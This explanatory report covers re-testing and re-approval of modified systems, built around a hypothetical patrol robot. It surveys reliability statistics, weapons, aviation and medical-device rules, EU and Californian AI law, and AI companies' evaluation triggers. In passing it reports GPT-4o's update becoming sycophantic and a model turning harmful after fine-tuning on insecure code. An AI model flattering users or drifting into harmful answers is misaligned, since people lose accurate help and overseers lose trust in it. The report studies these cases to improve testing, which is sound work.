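- how sure they are that the old system's failure probability is no higher than some figure
- how sure they are that the new system is no worse than the old one

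The method then searches all the priors that fit these beliefs and uses the one that gives the worst result.

Suppose an assessor is 99% sure that the old system fails on at most one demand in 1,000, and 90% sure that the new one is no worse. The 1% doubt and the 10% doubt may not overlap, so the assessor can be only 89% sure that both beliefs are true. Before any tests, the worst case is that the remaining 11% belongs to a system that fails every time:

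0.89 × 0.001 + 0.11 × 1 = 0.111

The expected failure probability is therefore 11%, which is too high to be useful. But one test without a failure rules out a system that always fails. After ten such tests, the worst remaining possibility is a system that fails about once in ten demands, which is often enough to matter but could still have passed all ten. The expected failure probability then drops to about 0.5%.

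| Clean tests of the new system | 90% sure it is no worse | 99% sure | Certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.111 | 0.021 | 0.011 |
| 10 | 0.00513 | 0.00171 | 0.00135 |
| 1,000 | 0.00104 | 0.00101 | 0.00100 |
| 10,000 | 0.00100 | 0.00100 | 0.00100 |

The old record helps the new system reach about the old level quickly, but no amount of clean testing takes the result below 0.001, because "at most 0.001" and "no worse" still allow the old system to be exactly that bad and the new one to be no better. To go lower, the assessor needs a stronger belief about the old system. If they are also 50% sure that it has no faults at all, 10,000 clean tests bring the figure in the first column down to 0.000037. That may be a reasonable belief about a simple shutdown program, but nobody could hold it about the robot's detector, which has already missed people.

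Doubt about the change can cancel the benefit of evidence about the old system. In another example, Littlewood and colleagues give the assessor a complete prior for the old system. If the assessor is certain that the new system is no worse, 100,000 clean tests support a claim that would take about 175,000 under the trial formula at 99% confidence. If the assessor is only 90% confident of this, the same 100,000 tests support a claim that would take just 40,394 under the formula. The comparison is rough, because their method gives an expected value and the formula gives a confidence bound, but it suggests that an assessor with serious doubts about a change may do better to test the new system on its own.

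Littlewood and colleagues also warn that reusing the old system's prior for a new system is too optimistic, even if the new system is certainly no worse. Suppose, as an invented example, that the old system's failure rate is equally likely to be 0.0001 or 0.01. If the new system has the same two possibilities, 1,000 tests without a failure almost rule out the higher rate, and the expected failure rate falls to 0.0001. But the engineers may have partly repaired the bad version, so that it fails at a rate of 0.001. Testing is then less likely to expose it, and the expected failure rate after the same 1,000 tests is 0.00036.

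Salako and colleagues suggest basing confidence that a change is an improvement on how often similar fixes have made things worse. If four of a firm's last 40 comparable updates reduced reliability, 90% confidence is a defensible starting point. Littlewood and colleagues knew of no real assessment in which anyone had quantified this confidence. They also point out that a component can be more reliable by its own specification and still make the whole system less reliable, as the second supplier's camera did.

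The same mathematics should apply when an unchanged system moves to an environment believed to be no more demanding. Littlewood and colleagues mention Ariane 5's navigation unit as a case where that belief was wrong.

### Crediting fixes before testing them

Military engineers often improve a prototype by testing it, analysing each failure, changing the design and testing again. They use *reliability growth models* to estimate how reliable the system has become, drawing on the whole series of tests instead of only the last one. The most common model in American defence programmes, according to the National Research Council, gives the failure rate after a total test time *T* as

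failure rate = *μβT*^(*β* − 1)

Here *μ* sets the scale, and a *β* below 1 means that the system is improving. If *μ* is 1 and *β* is 0.5, the expected number of failures is ten in the first 100 hours and ten more in the next 300. The average over the 400 hours is one failure every 20 hours, but the modelled rate at 400 hours is one every 40. This estimate uses the old failures while allowing for the improvement since they occurred.

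The model assumes that the design is the only thing that changes between tests. If engineers test a system in the cold, fix what fails and then test it in the heat, reliability may seem to fall even though they have removed faults.

Fixes that engineers make after the last test pose the greater danger. ReliaWiki's *Crow Extended* separates *demonstrated* reliability, which comes from the test data, from *projected* reliability, which adds the expected effect of delayed fixes. Hall's (2008) dissertation describes these projections as estimates of the reliability a system could achieve if fixes work to a specified degree. Analysts express that degree as a *fix effectiveness factor*. ReliaSoft's *Reliability Growth Analysis* reports a typical average of 0.70, meaning that a fix removes 70% of the failures from one cause. Because the factor comes from experts or past projects, it describes fixes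 in general, and a particular fix may be less effective.

Suppose an early build of the robot failed on 20 of 1,000 approaches, a demonstrated failure rate of 2%, and the engineers then fixed the cause of 16 of those failures. With a factor of 0.70, the projected rate is (4 + 16 × 0.3) / 1,000, or 0.88%, which is within the limit, but with a factor of 0.60 it is 1.04%, which is above it. The sign-off would depend on whether an expert assigned 0.60 or 0.70 to a repair that nobody had tested, and neither figure allows for new faults the repair might introduce.

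Some methods have discounted past failures once engineers had fixed their causes. Two such schemes, used for certain American missiles, strongly overstated reliability in simulations, especially when the missiles were improving only modestly. People can also remove failures from the record before analysts enter the data into a model. The National Research Council's *Statistics, Testing, and Defense Acquisition* (1998) describes "scoring conferences", at which six to eight people, including the programme manager's representatives, decide which events count as failures.

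In its 2015 review, the National Research Council suggested that the Department of Defense stop accepting paper studies of planned improvements as grounds for moving to operational testing, and require tests of the whole system instead. It also suggested adding trials to the operational test to check whether late repairs had worked. It wanted a full written explanation whenever anyone removed a failure from the data.

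The review had reason to be strict, because half of the 52 major systems that the Pentagon's test office reported on between 2006 and 2011 missed their reliability thresholds, and all 52 went into full-rate production. The National Research Council generally traces such shortfalls to poor reliability in the earliest tests, which later work did not make up for. A reliability projection is useful for budgeting testing and repair, but a sign-off should use the demonstrated figure.

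### Driving 275 million miles after every update

In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, an American research organisation, asked how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show that they were as safe as human drivers. They used an American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Treating each mile as a trial gives

*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.0000000109) ≈ 275 million miles

without a death, at 95% confidence. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about twelve and a half years.

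Developers change a car's software much more often than that. If the earlier miles stopped counting after each update, a company that updated its cars every month would need about 15,000 of them driving without a break, and would have to start again the next month. Even cars twice as safe as human drivers would have only a 22% chance of covering the distance without a death. The problem also arises outside the car industry. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out that IEC 61508 recognises how hard it is to demonstrate extremely high reliability by this kind of testing.

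One reply is that assessors already know something about the car before testing starts. Salako and colleagues round the target to one death per 100 million miles, for which the formula requires 300 million miles without a death. If an assessor is already 90% sure that the car is a hundred times safer than the target, 75.5 million such miles are enough for 95% confidence, even with the worst prior that fits this belief. Driving them would still take the hundred cars more than three years, and someone has to justify being 90% sure of a rate of one death per 10 billion miles.

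An assessor might also use the old version's miles. Salako and colleagues found that a good record in one situation can reduce the miles needed in another, sometimes to zero, but only if the assessor has strong reasons to think the second is no worse. Oddly, beyond a certain point, more clean miles for the old version increase the number the new one needs. This happens because the assessor's stated beliefs don't rule out that, if the old version is superb, the new one is just bad enough to miss the target, and a longer record makes this combination seem more likely. Salako and colleagues expect readers to object to such a belief, and say absurd results like this may mean that the assessor knows something relevant but hasn't stated it.

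Engineers can count events that are more common than deaths. If a type of crash happened once every 500,000 miles, 1.5 million miles without one would show that the new version was no worse, and the hundred cars could drive that in less than a month. But this helps only if crashes predict deaths. An update could prevent many scrapes in car parks but introduce a rare failure at motorway speed. Simulation can supply millions of difficult situations overnight, though Zhao points out that the assessor then needs an argument connecting the simulation to real driving.

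These replies all reduce the amount of driving needed by relying on other evidence, which the developer has to be able to defend every time the software changes. None of them shows that road testing alone could be enough after each update.

### Comparing two versions on the same cases

A developer can learn much more about an update by running both versions on the same cases. This *paired comparison* uses only the cases where exactly one version is right, because the others don't show which version is better. If the versions were equally good, each of the cases used would be as likely to favour one as the other.

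Suppose an old version gets 900 of 1,000 cases right and a new one gets 920. The strength of the evidence depends on how many cases changed:

| Newly wrong | Newly right | Probability of a split at least this uneven if the versions were equally good |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 | 0.2% |
| 70 | 90 | 13% |

The totals are the same in both rows, but only the first row is convincing evidence of an improvement. The coin-toss calculation also gave the figure of one in 3,600 for the robot's detector at dusk.

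A paired test can also replace a guess about how much weight to give the old evidence. The new version's failure rate is at most the old version's rate plus the share of cases that the update breaks. If 299 representative cases show no new failure, the trial formula gives 95% confidence that the update breaks fewer than 1% of cases.

That still isn't enough for the robot firm. The old test showed a failure rate below 1%, and adding another 1% for the change gives a limit of 2%. To keep the total below 1%, the firm could show that the old failure rate and the increase from the change are each below 0.5%, which takes 598 clean trials of the old version and 598 clean pairs. Each result has up to a 5% chance of being wrong, so the confidence in the total is only 90%. If the old record barely met the limit, any allowance for failures added by the change can push the total above it.

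Pairing works well for recordings and written prompts because both versions can receive the same input. It works less well for braking tests because a person never walks into a robot's path in exactly the same way twice.

### Two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, evaluated two checkpoints of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on a simulated cyber attack. The earlier checkpoint succeeded in 3 of 10 runs and the later one in 6 of 10. This difference doesn't by itself show that the model had become twice as good at the attack.

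These runs have no natural pairs, so the right test is *Fisher's exact test*. Given 9 successes in 20 runs, it calculates the probability that chance alone would divide the successes between two groups of ten at least as unevenly as 6 and 3. That probability is 37% (*p* ≈ 0.37), which is far too high to show that the checkpoints differ.

The result doesn't show that the two checkpoints are the same either. It is roughly compatible with anything from a fall of 12 percentage points in the success rate to a rise of 60. If the true success rates were 30% and 60%, a test with ten runs of each checkpoint would find a significant difference, at the usual 5% level, only about one time in eight. The testers would need about 50 runs of each to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference.

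Someone deciding whether the earlier checkpoint's evaluation still holds therefore can't rely on a finding of "no significant difference". They should decide in advance how large a rise in the success rate would matter, and run enough tests to rule out a rise of that size. Until then, the cautious choice is to plan for the higher rate. Some decisions don't need the comparison, because three successes in ten already show that the model can carry out the attack.

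### The robot's new trials

The full-precision detector and the first quantised one both missed 0.75% of people in the earlier recordings. A robot with that miss rate is within the limit, but if the safety manager orders 299 new approaches, it has only an 11% chance of stopping every time. The prototype's perfect score may have been partly due to luck or easier conditions.

The firm can allow a failure or two if it plans a longer test. All three plans below give 95% confidence that the failure rate is under 1%.

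| Failures allowed | Approaches | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.75% | Chance of passing if it is 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 11% | 55% |
| 1 | 473 | 13% | 76% |
| 2 | 628 | 15% | 87% |

The firm has to choose a test plan before it starts. If it aims for 299 approaches without a failure and extends the test to 473 if one fails, a robot that fails 1% of the time has a 7.6% chance of passing instead of 5%.

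A longer test hardly helps a robot that is only just good enough. The engineers should first improve the detector until it misses about 0.2% of people in fresh recordings, and then run the 628 approaches, spread over several production robots. Even a robot that good would miss about one person in 628 approaches, so the firm should use a padded dummy on a moving track instead of a person. It also has to check that the detector doesn't find the dummy more easily than it finds people.

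## When rules require a new test or a new approval

So far the robot firm has decided for itself when a change needs a new test. Makers of airliners, medical devices and weapons have less freedom because their regulators set *re-test triggers*, conditions that require new testing or a new approval. AI developers now face some of these triggers too, and have written others for themselves.

| Field | What counts as a significant change | Who decides | What the developer must redo |
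|---|---|---|---|
| American autonomous weapons | For testing, any change after the first operational test. For approval, a substantial difference in algorithms, mission, environment, targets or expected countermeasures | The military service, the Pentagon's test office and senior officials | Tests of critical safety features, sometimes an operational test of the whole weapon, sometimes two senior reviews |
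| American airliners | A new general configuration, new principles of construction, or certification assumptions that no longer hold | The regulator, after the manufacturer's proposal | Proof that the areas affected meet today's rules instead of older ones |
| American medical devices of moderate risk | A change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or a major change in intended use | The manufacturer | A submission to the regulator before selling the changed device |
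| High-risk AI systems in the EU | An unplanned change that affects compliance, or a new intended purpose | Usually the provider | The conformity assessment |
| The largest general-purpose AI models in the EU | Anything that materially undermines the case that the risks are acceptable | The developer, under the EU's supervision | The affected parts of the risk assessment, and a report |
| The largest AI models in California | A "substantially modified" model, by the developer's own criteria | The developer | A public report |
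| AI companies' own policies | Usually a notable rise in capability | The company | Evaluations of dangerous capabilities |

### Autonomous weapons

The US Department of Defense's policy, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. The directive doesn't cover unarmed machines such as the patrol robot, but it is unusually detailed about when a new test or approval is required, and the robot is a convenient example for explaining those conditions.

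After a weapon's initial operational test, any change must be verified and tested enough to ensure that critical safety features have not degraded. Testers must also look for new *operating states*. DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office, can order tailored tests of each new or revised state. A change to the *state transition matrix* may require another operational test of the whole weapon.

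An operating state is a variable or set of variables that reflects the system's status. The state transition matrix describes which states the system can move between. A simple one for the robot might look like this:

| From | To full speed | To slow | To stopped | To charging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | – | Yes | Yes | No |
| Slow | Yes | – | Yes | Yes |
| Stopped | No | Yes | – | No |
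| Charging | No | Yes | No | – |

Suppose the engineers enable the robot to reverse. Reversing is a new state, so they test how the robot behaves while it reverses. They also consider eight new transitions, four into reverse and four out of it. For example, they consider whether the robot can go straight from full speed into reverse.

Now suppose they save time by letting the robot go directly from stopped to full speed. This adds no state and changes only one "No" to "Yes". But a robot that has stopped for one person could now set off at two metres per second as a second person steps out behind the first. The change affects every situation where the robot stops, so it makes sense to test the whole robot.

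The matrix works much less well for a learned model. When the engineers quantised the detector, no entry in this table changed. The robot could still stop from full speed, but it no longer stopped for some people at dusk.

The engineers could count the detector's internal values as part of the robot's state, since the definition is broad enough to allow it. The trigger would then require a test of everything, whereas without those values it misses the change. Even 100 values that can each be only on or off have 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10³⁰, so nearly every image would put the robot in a new state, and nearly every retrained detector would change the matrix.

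The directive's broader requirements would still cover the quantised detector, because they apply to any change. The military services must also monitor for changes in a weapon's design or environment that call for more testing. But under these requirements people must judge which tests are appropriate, whereas the matrix was meant to give a more definite answer.

The directive also requires testers to confirm that the algorithms in AI weapons can be reprogrammed rapidly on new data. This lets the military correct unintended behaviour quickly, but each correction is another change that needs testing. If engineers can retrain a weapon overnight but the re-test takes three months, the military has to wait or use the retrained weapon untested.

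#### When a modified weapon needs new approval

Unless an exemption applies, three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve it both times. The third approval comes from the under secretary for research before development and from the under secretary for acquisition before fielding. The main exemptions are for semi-autonomous weapons and for some supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against incoming objects such as missiles.

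A modified version needs both approvals again if its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from those of the approved weapon. The rule usefully covers operating conditions as well as design, so a version meant for cities might need a new review even if its software is nearly the same as that of an approved desert version.

The directive's weakness is that it doesn't define a substantial difference. Whether a successor needs a new approval therefore depends largely on how broadly officials worded the first one. An approval for use against "military vehicles" covers more successors than one for use against "tanks in open desert". The military service makes the first judgement, though it can ask a Pentagon working group for advice.

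A weapon can also come to need review without any engineering change. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* describes weapons that can operate autonomously but count as semi-autonomous only because of the military's rules for using them. One possible example is the Altius drone from the American defence company Anduril. It can find and track targets by itself, but an operator still makes the final decision to attack, according to a 2023 interview with Anduril's chief executive. If a commander dropped that step, the drone could need senior approval even with the same hardware and software. The directive forbids commanders to use or modify weapons in this way without that approval.

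Calling a weapon a prototype doesn't avoid the review either, because putting a prototype into operational use counts as fielding.

When military need is urgent, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior reviews, but the waiver clause does not cover the directive's testing requirements. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) reports that Congress now requires written notice of each waiver within 30 days, including the reason and the expected duration. It suggests also requiring an update when a waiver runs longer than expected, because a temporary exception could otherwise last for years without Congress noticing.

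#### The order to revise the directive

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. His order, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), cites the rapid development of AI. According to *Defining Autonomy*, by the Washington research institute CSIS, the directive had no fixed revision cycle before this.

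The order also requires government agencies to ensure that no company can "materially modify" an AI system that the armed forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. This matters because a vendor can change a hosted model without touching anything on the customer's premises. But the order doesn't define a material modification. If vendors decide what is material, they may not seek approval for changes they wrongly consider minor. OpenAI, for example, had expected the effects of its sycophantic GPT-4o update to be subtle.

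Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, objected in a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth a week after the order. He argued that a rushed update could weaken safeguards and lead to friendly fire or civilian deaths. He added that allies might then restrict American access to their bases, which would give adversaries a reason to manipulate hastily fielded weapons into causing such incidents. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* reported that he wanted answers by 26 June. Gallego warned about compressed testing, but he did not ask in any of his six questions when a modified weapon should be tested again.

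The update was due by 3 September. In March the Congressional Research Service (2026) listed the January 2023 version as the latest, and in late July Just Security described the update as still pending. News coverage up to 2 December mentioned no new version, but one may exist, so a programme manager should check the Pentagon's directives website before relying on the 2023 text. Basumallik and colleagues note that the Pentagon must brief the congressional defence committees within 30 days of any change to the directive.

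Congress may settle some of this itself. A Senate committee's draft would write the review process into law and set criteria for testing (Liang, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026). The draft would rely heavily on DOT&E, whose budget the Pentagon has proposed to cut by two thirds. The House draft leaves more to the Pentagon and would give it a year to update its policy. As of 17 November, Congress still had to negotiate and pass the final bill (The Legal 500, *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook*, 2026).

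#### Rules against repeating a review

A rule can also forbid a new review unless a condition is met. On 28 September Hegseth signed a memo to speed up the use of weapons against drones. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, the memo bars the military services from repeating a weapons safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates a new risk. The services must also use existing clearances and test results to speed up approvals elsewhere in the department.

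This prevents waste, because the Navy gains little by reviewing a weapon identical to one the Army has already reviewed for the same use. But the wording affects which reviews are barred. The version in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty* bars repeat reviews of the same "system, configuration and use case". A robot with a quantised detector might count as the same system with the same use, but it has a different configuration.

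The exception for new risks is harder to apply, because the review is one of the main ways to discover a new risk. The robot firm didn't know that quantisation was dangerous until it compared the two detectors at dusk. If it had needed to prove a new risk first, it might never have run the comparison. Reviewers should check the wording in the corrected copy of the memo, which Hegseth issued in November (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*).

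Another new Pentagon rule avoids the problem because it applies to changes of any size. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes an instruction, in force since 8 September, under which a person must review and approve every AI-generated change to a safety-critical or security-critical function. Development teams must also record which AI models and versions they used.

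### Airliners

The FAA approves an airliner's design by issuing a *type certificate*, based on the safety rules that applied to that design. Manufacturers often develop new versions under the same certificate for decades. The 737 received its original certificate in 1967, and the FAA approved the 737 MAX as an amendment to it in 2017.

Under the *changed product rule*, section 21.101 of the federal aviation regulations, the starting point is that a changed aircraft must meet the rules in force when the manufacturer applies for the change. The manufacturer can use older rules in three situations:

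- The change is not significant.
- The change does not affect the area in question.
- Meeting the newer rules would be impractical or would not contribute materially to safety.

A change is automatically significant if it alters the aircraft's general configuration or principles of construction, or invalidates the assumptions used to certify it. Replacing four engines with two would qualify. If a change is so extensive that the FAA would have to reinvestigate almost the whole design, the manufacturer needs a new type certificate.

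The word "significant" has a narrower meaning here than in the other fields. It determines which edition of the rules applies, and a change that isn't significant still needs evidence that the aircraft meets the older edition. The FAA also has to consider each change together with previous relevant design changes, so a manufacturer can't avoid the newer rules just by dividing a large redesign into small steps.

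The exceptions are more open to argument. Boeing obtained an exception for the 737 MAX from newer requirements for systems that alert pilots to faults, partly on the grounds that compliance would be impractical. The rule also depends on the regulator having a correct account of what each change affects, which it didn't have for MCAS.

After the two crashes, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. The act required the FAA to begin revising the process for amended certificates within two years and to have changes evaluated across the whole aircraft. This is sensible because comparing systems separately can miss how they interact. The FAA reviewed the rule with regulators from Europe, Canada and Brazil but had not completed the revision by early 2025. Manufacturers should check the current text before applying the three exceptions.

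### Medical devices

Most moderate-risk medical devices reach the American market through a submission called a *510(k)*, in which the manufacturer shows the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that its device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale.

After that, the manufacturer needs a new 510(k) for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or for a major change in intended use. The regulation applies to changes in the manufacturing process as well as in design and materials, so it would cover a problem like Fogbank's if the manufacturer realised the process mattered.

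The manufacturer makes the decision. If it concludes that it doesn't need a submission, it records its reasons in its own files, which the FDA may not see until an inspection. Guidance that the FDA published in 2017 gives a sequence of questions for software, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Does the change only strengthen cybersecurity, with no other effect on the device? If so, no submission is needed.
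2. Does it only restore the device to the specification that the FDA last cleared? If so, no submission is needed.
3. Does it create a risk of significant harm that the cleared device didn't adequately control, or require a new safeguard against such harm? If so, submit.
4. Could it significantly affect how well the device performs its medical purpose? If so, submit.

Two features of this guidance deserve copying. The manufacturer compares the new version with the one the FDA most recently cleared, so the comparison includes all the small changes made since then. It also has to reconsider its decision if routine testing produces an unexpected result. Suppose a company quantises software that detects tumours in scans and decides that no submission is needed. If its tests then show that the software misses more tumours in one group of patients, the company has to go through the guidance's questions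 again, even if average accuracy is unchanged.

The manufacturer has an incentive not to look too hard, though, since a submission costs money and delays the product.

The 510(k) system also allows chains of comparisons, which Welch and ECSS rule out for space equipment. A new device may therefore be many comparisons away from one tested in patients.

Riskier devices, such as implanted defibrillators, need a fuller approval before sale. Their manufacturers must apply for a supplement before making most changes that affect safety or effectiveness. For both groups, the FDA can also approve a plan for specified future changes in advance.

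### AI systems and models in the European Union

The EU's AI Act imposes its heaviest duties on high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Before selling one, the provider must put it through a *conformity assessment*, which checks it against the Act's requirements, including those for accuracy, human oversight and record-keeping.

Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification". Article 3(23) defines this as a change made after the system goes on sale or into service that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment. The change must also affect the system's compliance or alter its intended purpose.

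The second condition is fairly easy to apply. A company that turns a tool for scheduling interviews into one that rejects applicants has changed its purpose. The first condition is harder, because the provider has to know whether the change affects compliance before it can tell whether it must reassess compliance. A provider that quantises a detector and checks only its average accuracy may conclude that nothing has changed and never reassess the detector's compliance.

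For most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act, the provider also carries out the conformity assessment, so it decides both whether to reassess the system and whether the system passes. Another company that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes over the provider's duties, which at least makes clear who has to decide.

These duties don't apply yet. An amending law that came into force in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as lifts. The National Law Review reported the new dates in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Most systems put on the market before the duties begin will be subject to them only if the design later changes significantly. That gives providers a reason to leave old systems alone, even when a redesign would make them safer.

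#### General-purpose models

Different rules apply to general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. Developers of the most powerful ones can follow a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, to show they comply with the Act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed it.

Under the code, a developer must update its report on a model if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the case for the model's safety. Further training, new tools, a new way of using the model or a serious incident could do this. For its most capable models, the developer must normally provide an update at least every six months. It also runs lighter evaluations at points it defines in advance, for example by time, training compute or the number of users with access.

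Under the code's version of qualification by similarity, a developer can do less testing if a new model is similarly safe or safer than a reference model that has already gone through the full process. The new model must not score higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks or have known differences that could increase the risk. This is a reasonable way to avoid repeating work, but benchmarks can miss changes in behaviour, as they did with the GPT-4o update.

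Under European Commission guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model generally becomes the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original. For a model trained with 10²⁵ operations, the threshold is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

Anyone with the training records can check that figure, but it is a poor guide to safety. In one experiment, training a model on only 6,000 examples of insecure code led it to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. A company could make a similar change while staying far below the threshold. The figure works well enough for the Commission's purpose, which was to decide who has a provider's duties, but smaller modifications may still need testing.

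### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. A developer must publish a report when it releases a new model above this threshold or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk in the report.

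The law doesn't define "substantially modified". Each large developer has to explain in its published safety framework how it decides whether a modification is substantial enough to require a report. A developer could choose a very permissive criterion, so this is weaker than a common definition. It is still better than letting developers decide privately, because the public can read the criterion and the state can seek penalties if a developer doesn't follow its own framework.

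SB 53 also doesn't set a minimum amount of re-testing for a modified model. A developer could publish a report based on thin evidence, although readers would have a chance to notice.

### What makes AI companies evaluate again

The main AI companies also have voluntary policies on when to test models for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. The early versions decided this using *effective compute*, which is training compute adjusted for improvements in training methods.

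| Company | Earlier trigger | Later trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Every fourfold increase in effective compute, and every three months (2023). The 2024 version kept the fourfold increase but changed the period to six months of accumulated improvements | Regular Risk Reports, due every three to six months, with new models assessed as they arrive (2026) |
| OpenAI | Every doubling of effective compute (2023) | A new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a capability threshold whose risks existing safeguards don't address (2025) |
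| Google DeepMind | Every sixfold increase in effective compute, and every three months of fine-tuning progress (2024) | The first external release of a new frontier model, and later versions with meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance (2025) |

All three companies have therefore moved away from compute multiples as the main trigger. OpenAI's newer policy gives examples of what can prompt another evaluation, such as letting customers fine-tune a model, releasing its weights or adding significant features. It also covers minor updates that make a model unexpectedly capable. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI planned to rewrite its safety rules, so this policy may soon change.

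The companies had good reasons to drop the multiples, since developers can make a model much more capable without much more training. OpenAI tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3 by changing two settings, which left its training compute the same.

But a company can more easily dispute whether an improvement is "meaningful" or "material" than whether it has used four times as much compute, and the people deciding may have a release date to meet. The newer triggers are also circular, like the European one, because the company has to measure a model's capabilities to find out whether they have risen enough to require measuring. In practice, it can run cheap automated tests on every version and reserve the expensive evaluations for versions that do unusually well.

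Anthropic's regular reports partly solve the problem of many small updates, because the next report is due even if no single update was large enough to trigger an evaluation. A fixed date is useful even for a company that watches for sudden jumps.

These triggers all focus on severe risks, so a company that re-tests only when a dangerous capability increases can easily miss a change like GPT-4o becoming more sycophantic.

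### Trying the triggers on the robot

The robot's history is a fair test of these approaches. Its detector got worse only at dusk, a series of updates each delayed braking by 20 milliseconds, and a customer might use an unchanged robot in a darker depot.

| Trigger | Quantised detector | Ten small delays | Darker depot |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new state or transition | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Any change to safety-critical software | Caught | Caught each time | Missed |
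| A significant difference from the last approved version | Caught if someone checks dusk separately | Caught once the delays add up | Missed unless it counts as a new use |
| A large increase in training compute | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| A fixed date | Caught late | Caught late | Caught late, if the tests match the new depot |

The triggers that are easiest to measure work poorly here, except the one NASA uses for its software safety tests, which covers every change to safety-critical software. It catches the most changes and leaves the developer little to decide, but it is practical only if the tests are easy to repeat. Convening three senior Pentagon officials or seeking a new FDA clearance after every code change would not be feasible.

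Rules that use words such as "significant", "substantial" and "material" let people judge a change by its effects, which a numerical threshold doesn't allow. They also give the most discretion to whoever wants to release the product. Aviation handles this problem best in principle, because the regulator makes the final decision and takes earlier changes into account. The Boeing 737 MAX shows that this isn't enough if the manufacturer doesn't tell the regulator what has changed.

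The robot firm can combine two triggers. After any change to the camera, chip, detector, brakes or their settings, it would run the automated tests and report results for each kind of lighting. It would also need new trials with the padded dummy and a new signature if the miss rate in any lighting rose by more than half a percentage point above the baseline, if braking became more than 50 milliseconds slower, or if a customer's depot fell outside the recorded operating conditions. The firm should fix these limits before it sees the results, and the safety manager, who has no release date to meet, should decide any case that the limits don't settle.

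## Approving changes in advance and monitoring after release

The robot firm now has limits for deciding when a change needs new trials and a new signature. It also plans to retrain the detector every month on images from its customers' depots, but it can't hold a full review each time. Instead, the safety manager could approve a range of changes in advance, along with the test each one must pass.

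### The FDA's change control plans

The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that the FDA evaluates a medical device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely unchanged, but AI-enabled devices are expected to change. In December 2022 Congress therefore allowed the FDA to authorise a *predetermined change control plan* along with a device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without a new submission, even those that would normally need one.

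The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides a plan into three parts, which the agency kept when it reissued the guidance in August 2025:

- The *description of modifications* lists the planned changes and the performance the manufacturer expects from each. The FDA recommends a small number of specific, testable changes. The manufacturer also states how often it will make them, whether a person or the software itself will apply them, and whether every device will get the same version.
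- The *modification protocol* sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release it. It includes the pass limits. The developers can't use the test data for training, and the data should generally come from different sites.
- The *impact assessment* covers the benefits and risks of each change, how the tests control those risks, how the changes affect each other, and what happens if the manufacturer makes all of them.

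If a new version misses a pass limit, the manufacturer records the failure and doesn't release the change. The manufacturer can repeat the test only if it finds that the failure was unrelated to the plan.

The protocol compares each new version with both the original device and the previous version. The comparison with the original catches small losses that add up over several updates, as the robot's braking delays did.

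#### What falls outside a plan

The FDA illustrates the boundary with invented devices:

| Device | Change inside the plan | Change outside the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Patient monitor | Fewer false alarms, with almost the same sensitivity | Predicting an emergency before it begins |
| Software that analyses skin lesions | Use on more smartphones, if their cameras meet a minimum specification | Use with a heat-sensing camera, or by patients instead of medical staff |
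| Software that recommends ventilator settings | Retraining for patients with a particular condition | The same retraining, tested against a different reference standard |
| Software that checks feeding tubes on X-rays | Better detection of misplaced tubes | Detecting a collapsed lung |

The ventilator example shows that the FDA approves a change and its test together, so a manufacturer that alters the test loses the approval. The plan also doesn't cover an unlisted change, even if the results are good. The collapsed-lung detector was as accurate as the feeding-tube detector, but it still needed a new submission.

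*Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* points out that a plan also does not give blanket permission for a device to keep learning by itself or for the manufacturer to replace the model freely. The FDA will consider plans with automatic updates, but it suggests that manufacturers limit how far those updates can go. Changing the plan itself generally requires a new submission. A manufacturer that departs from its plan may be selling the device illegally.

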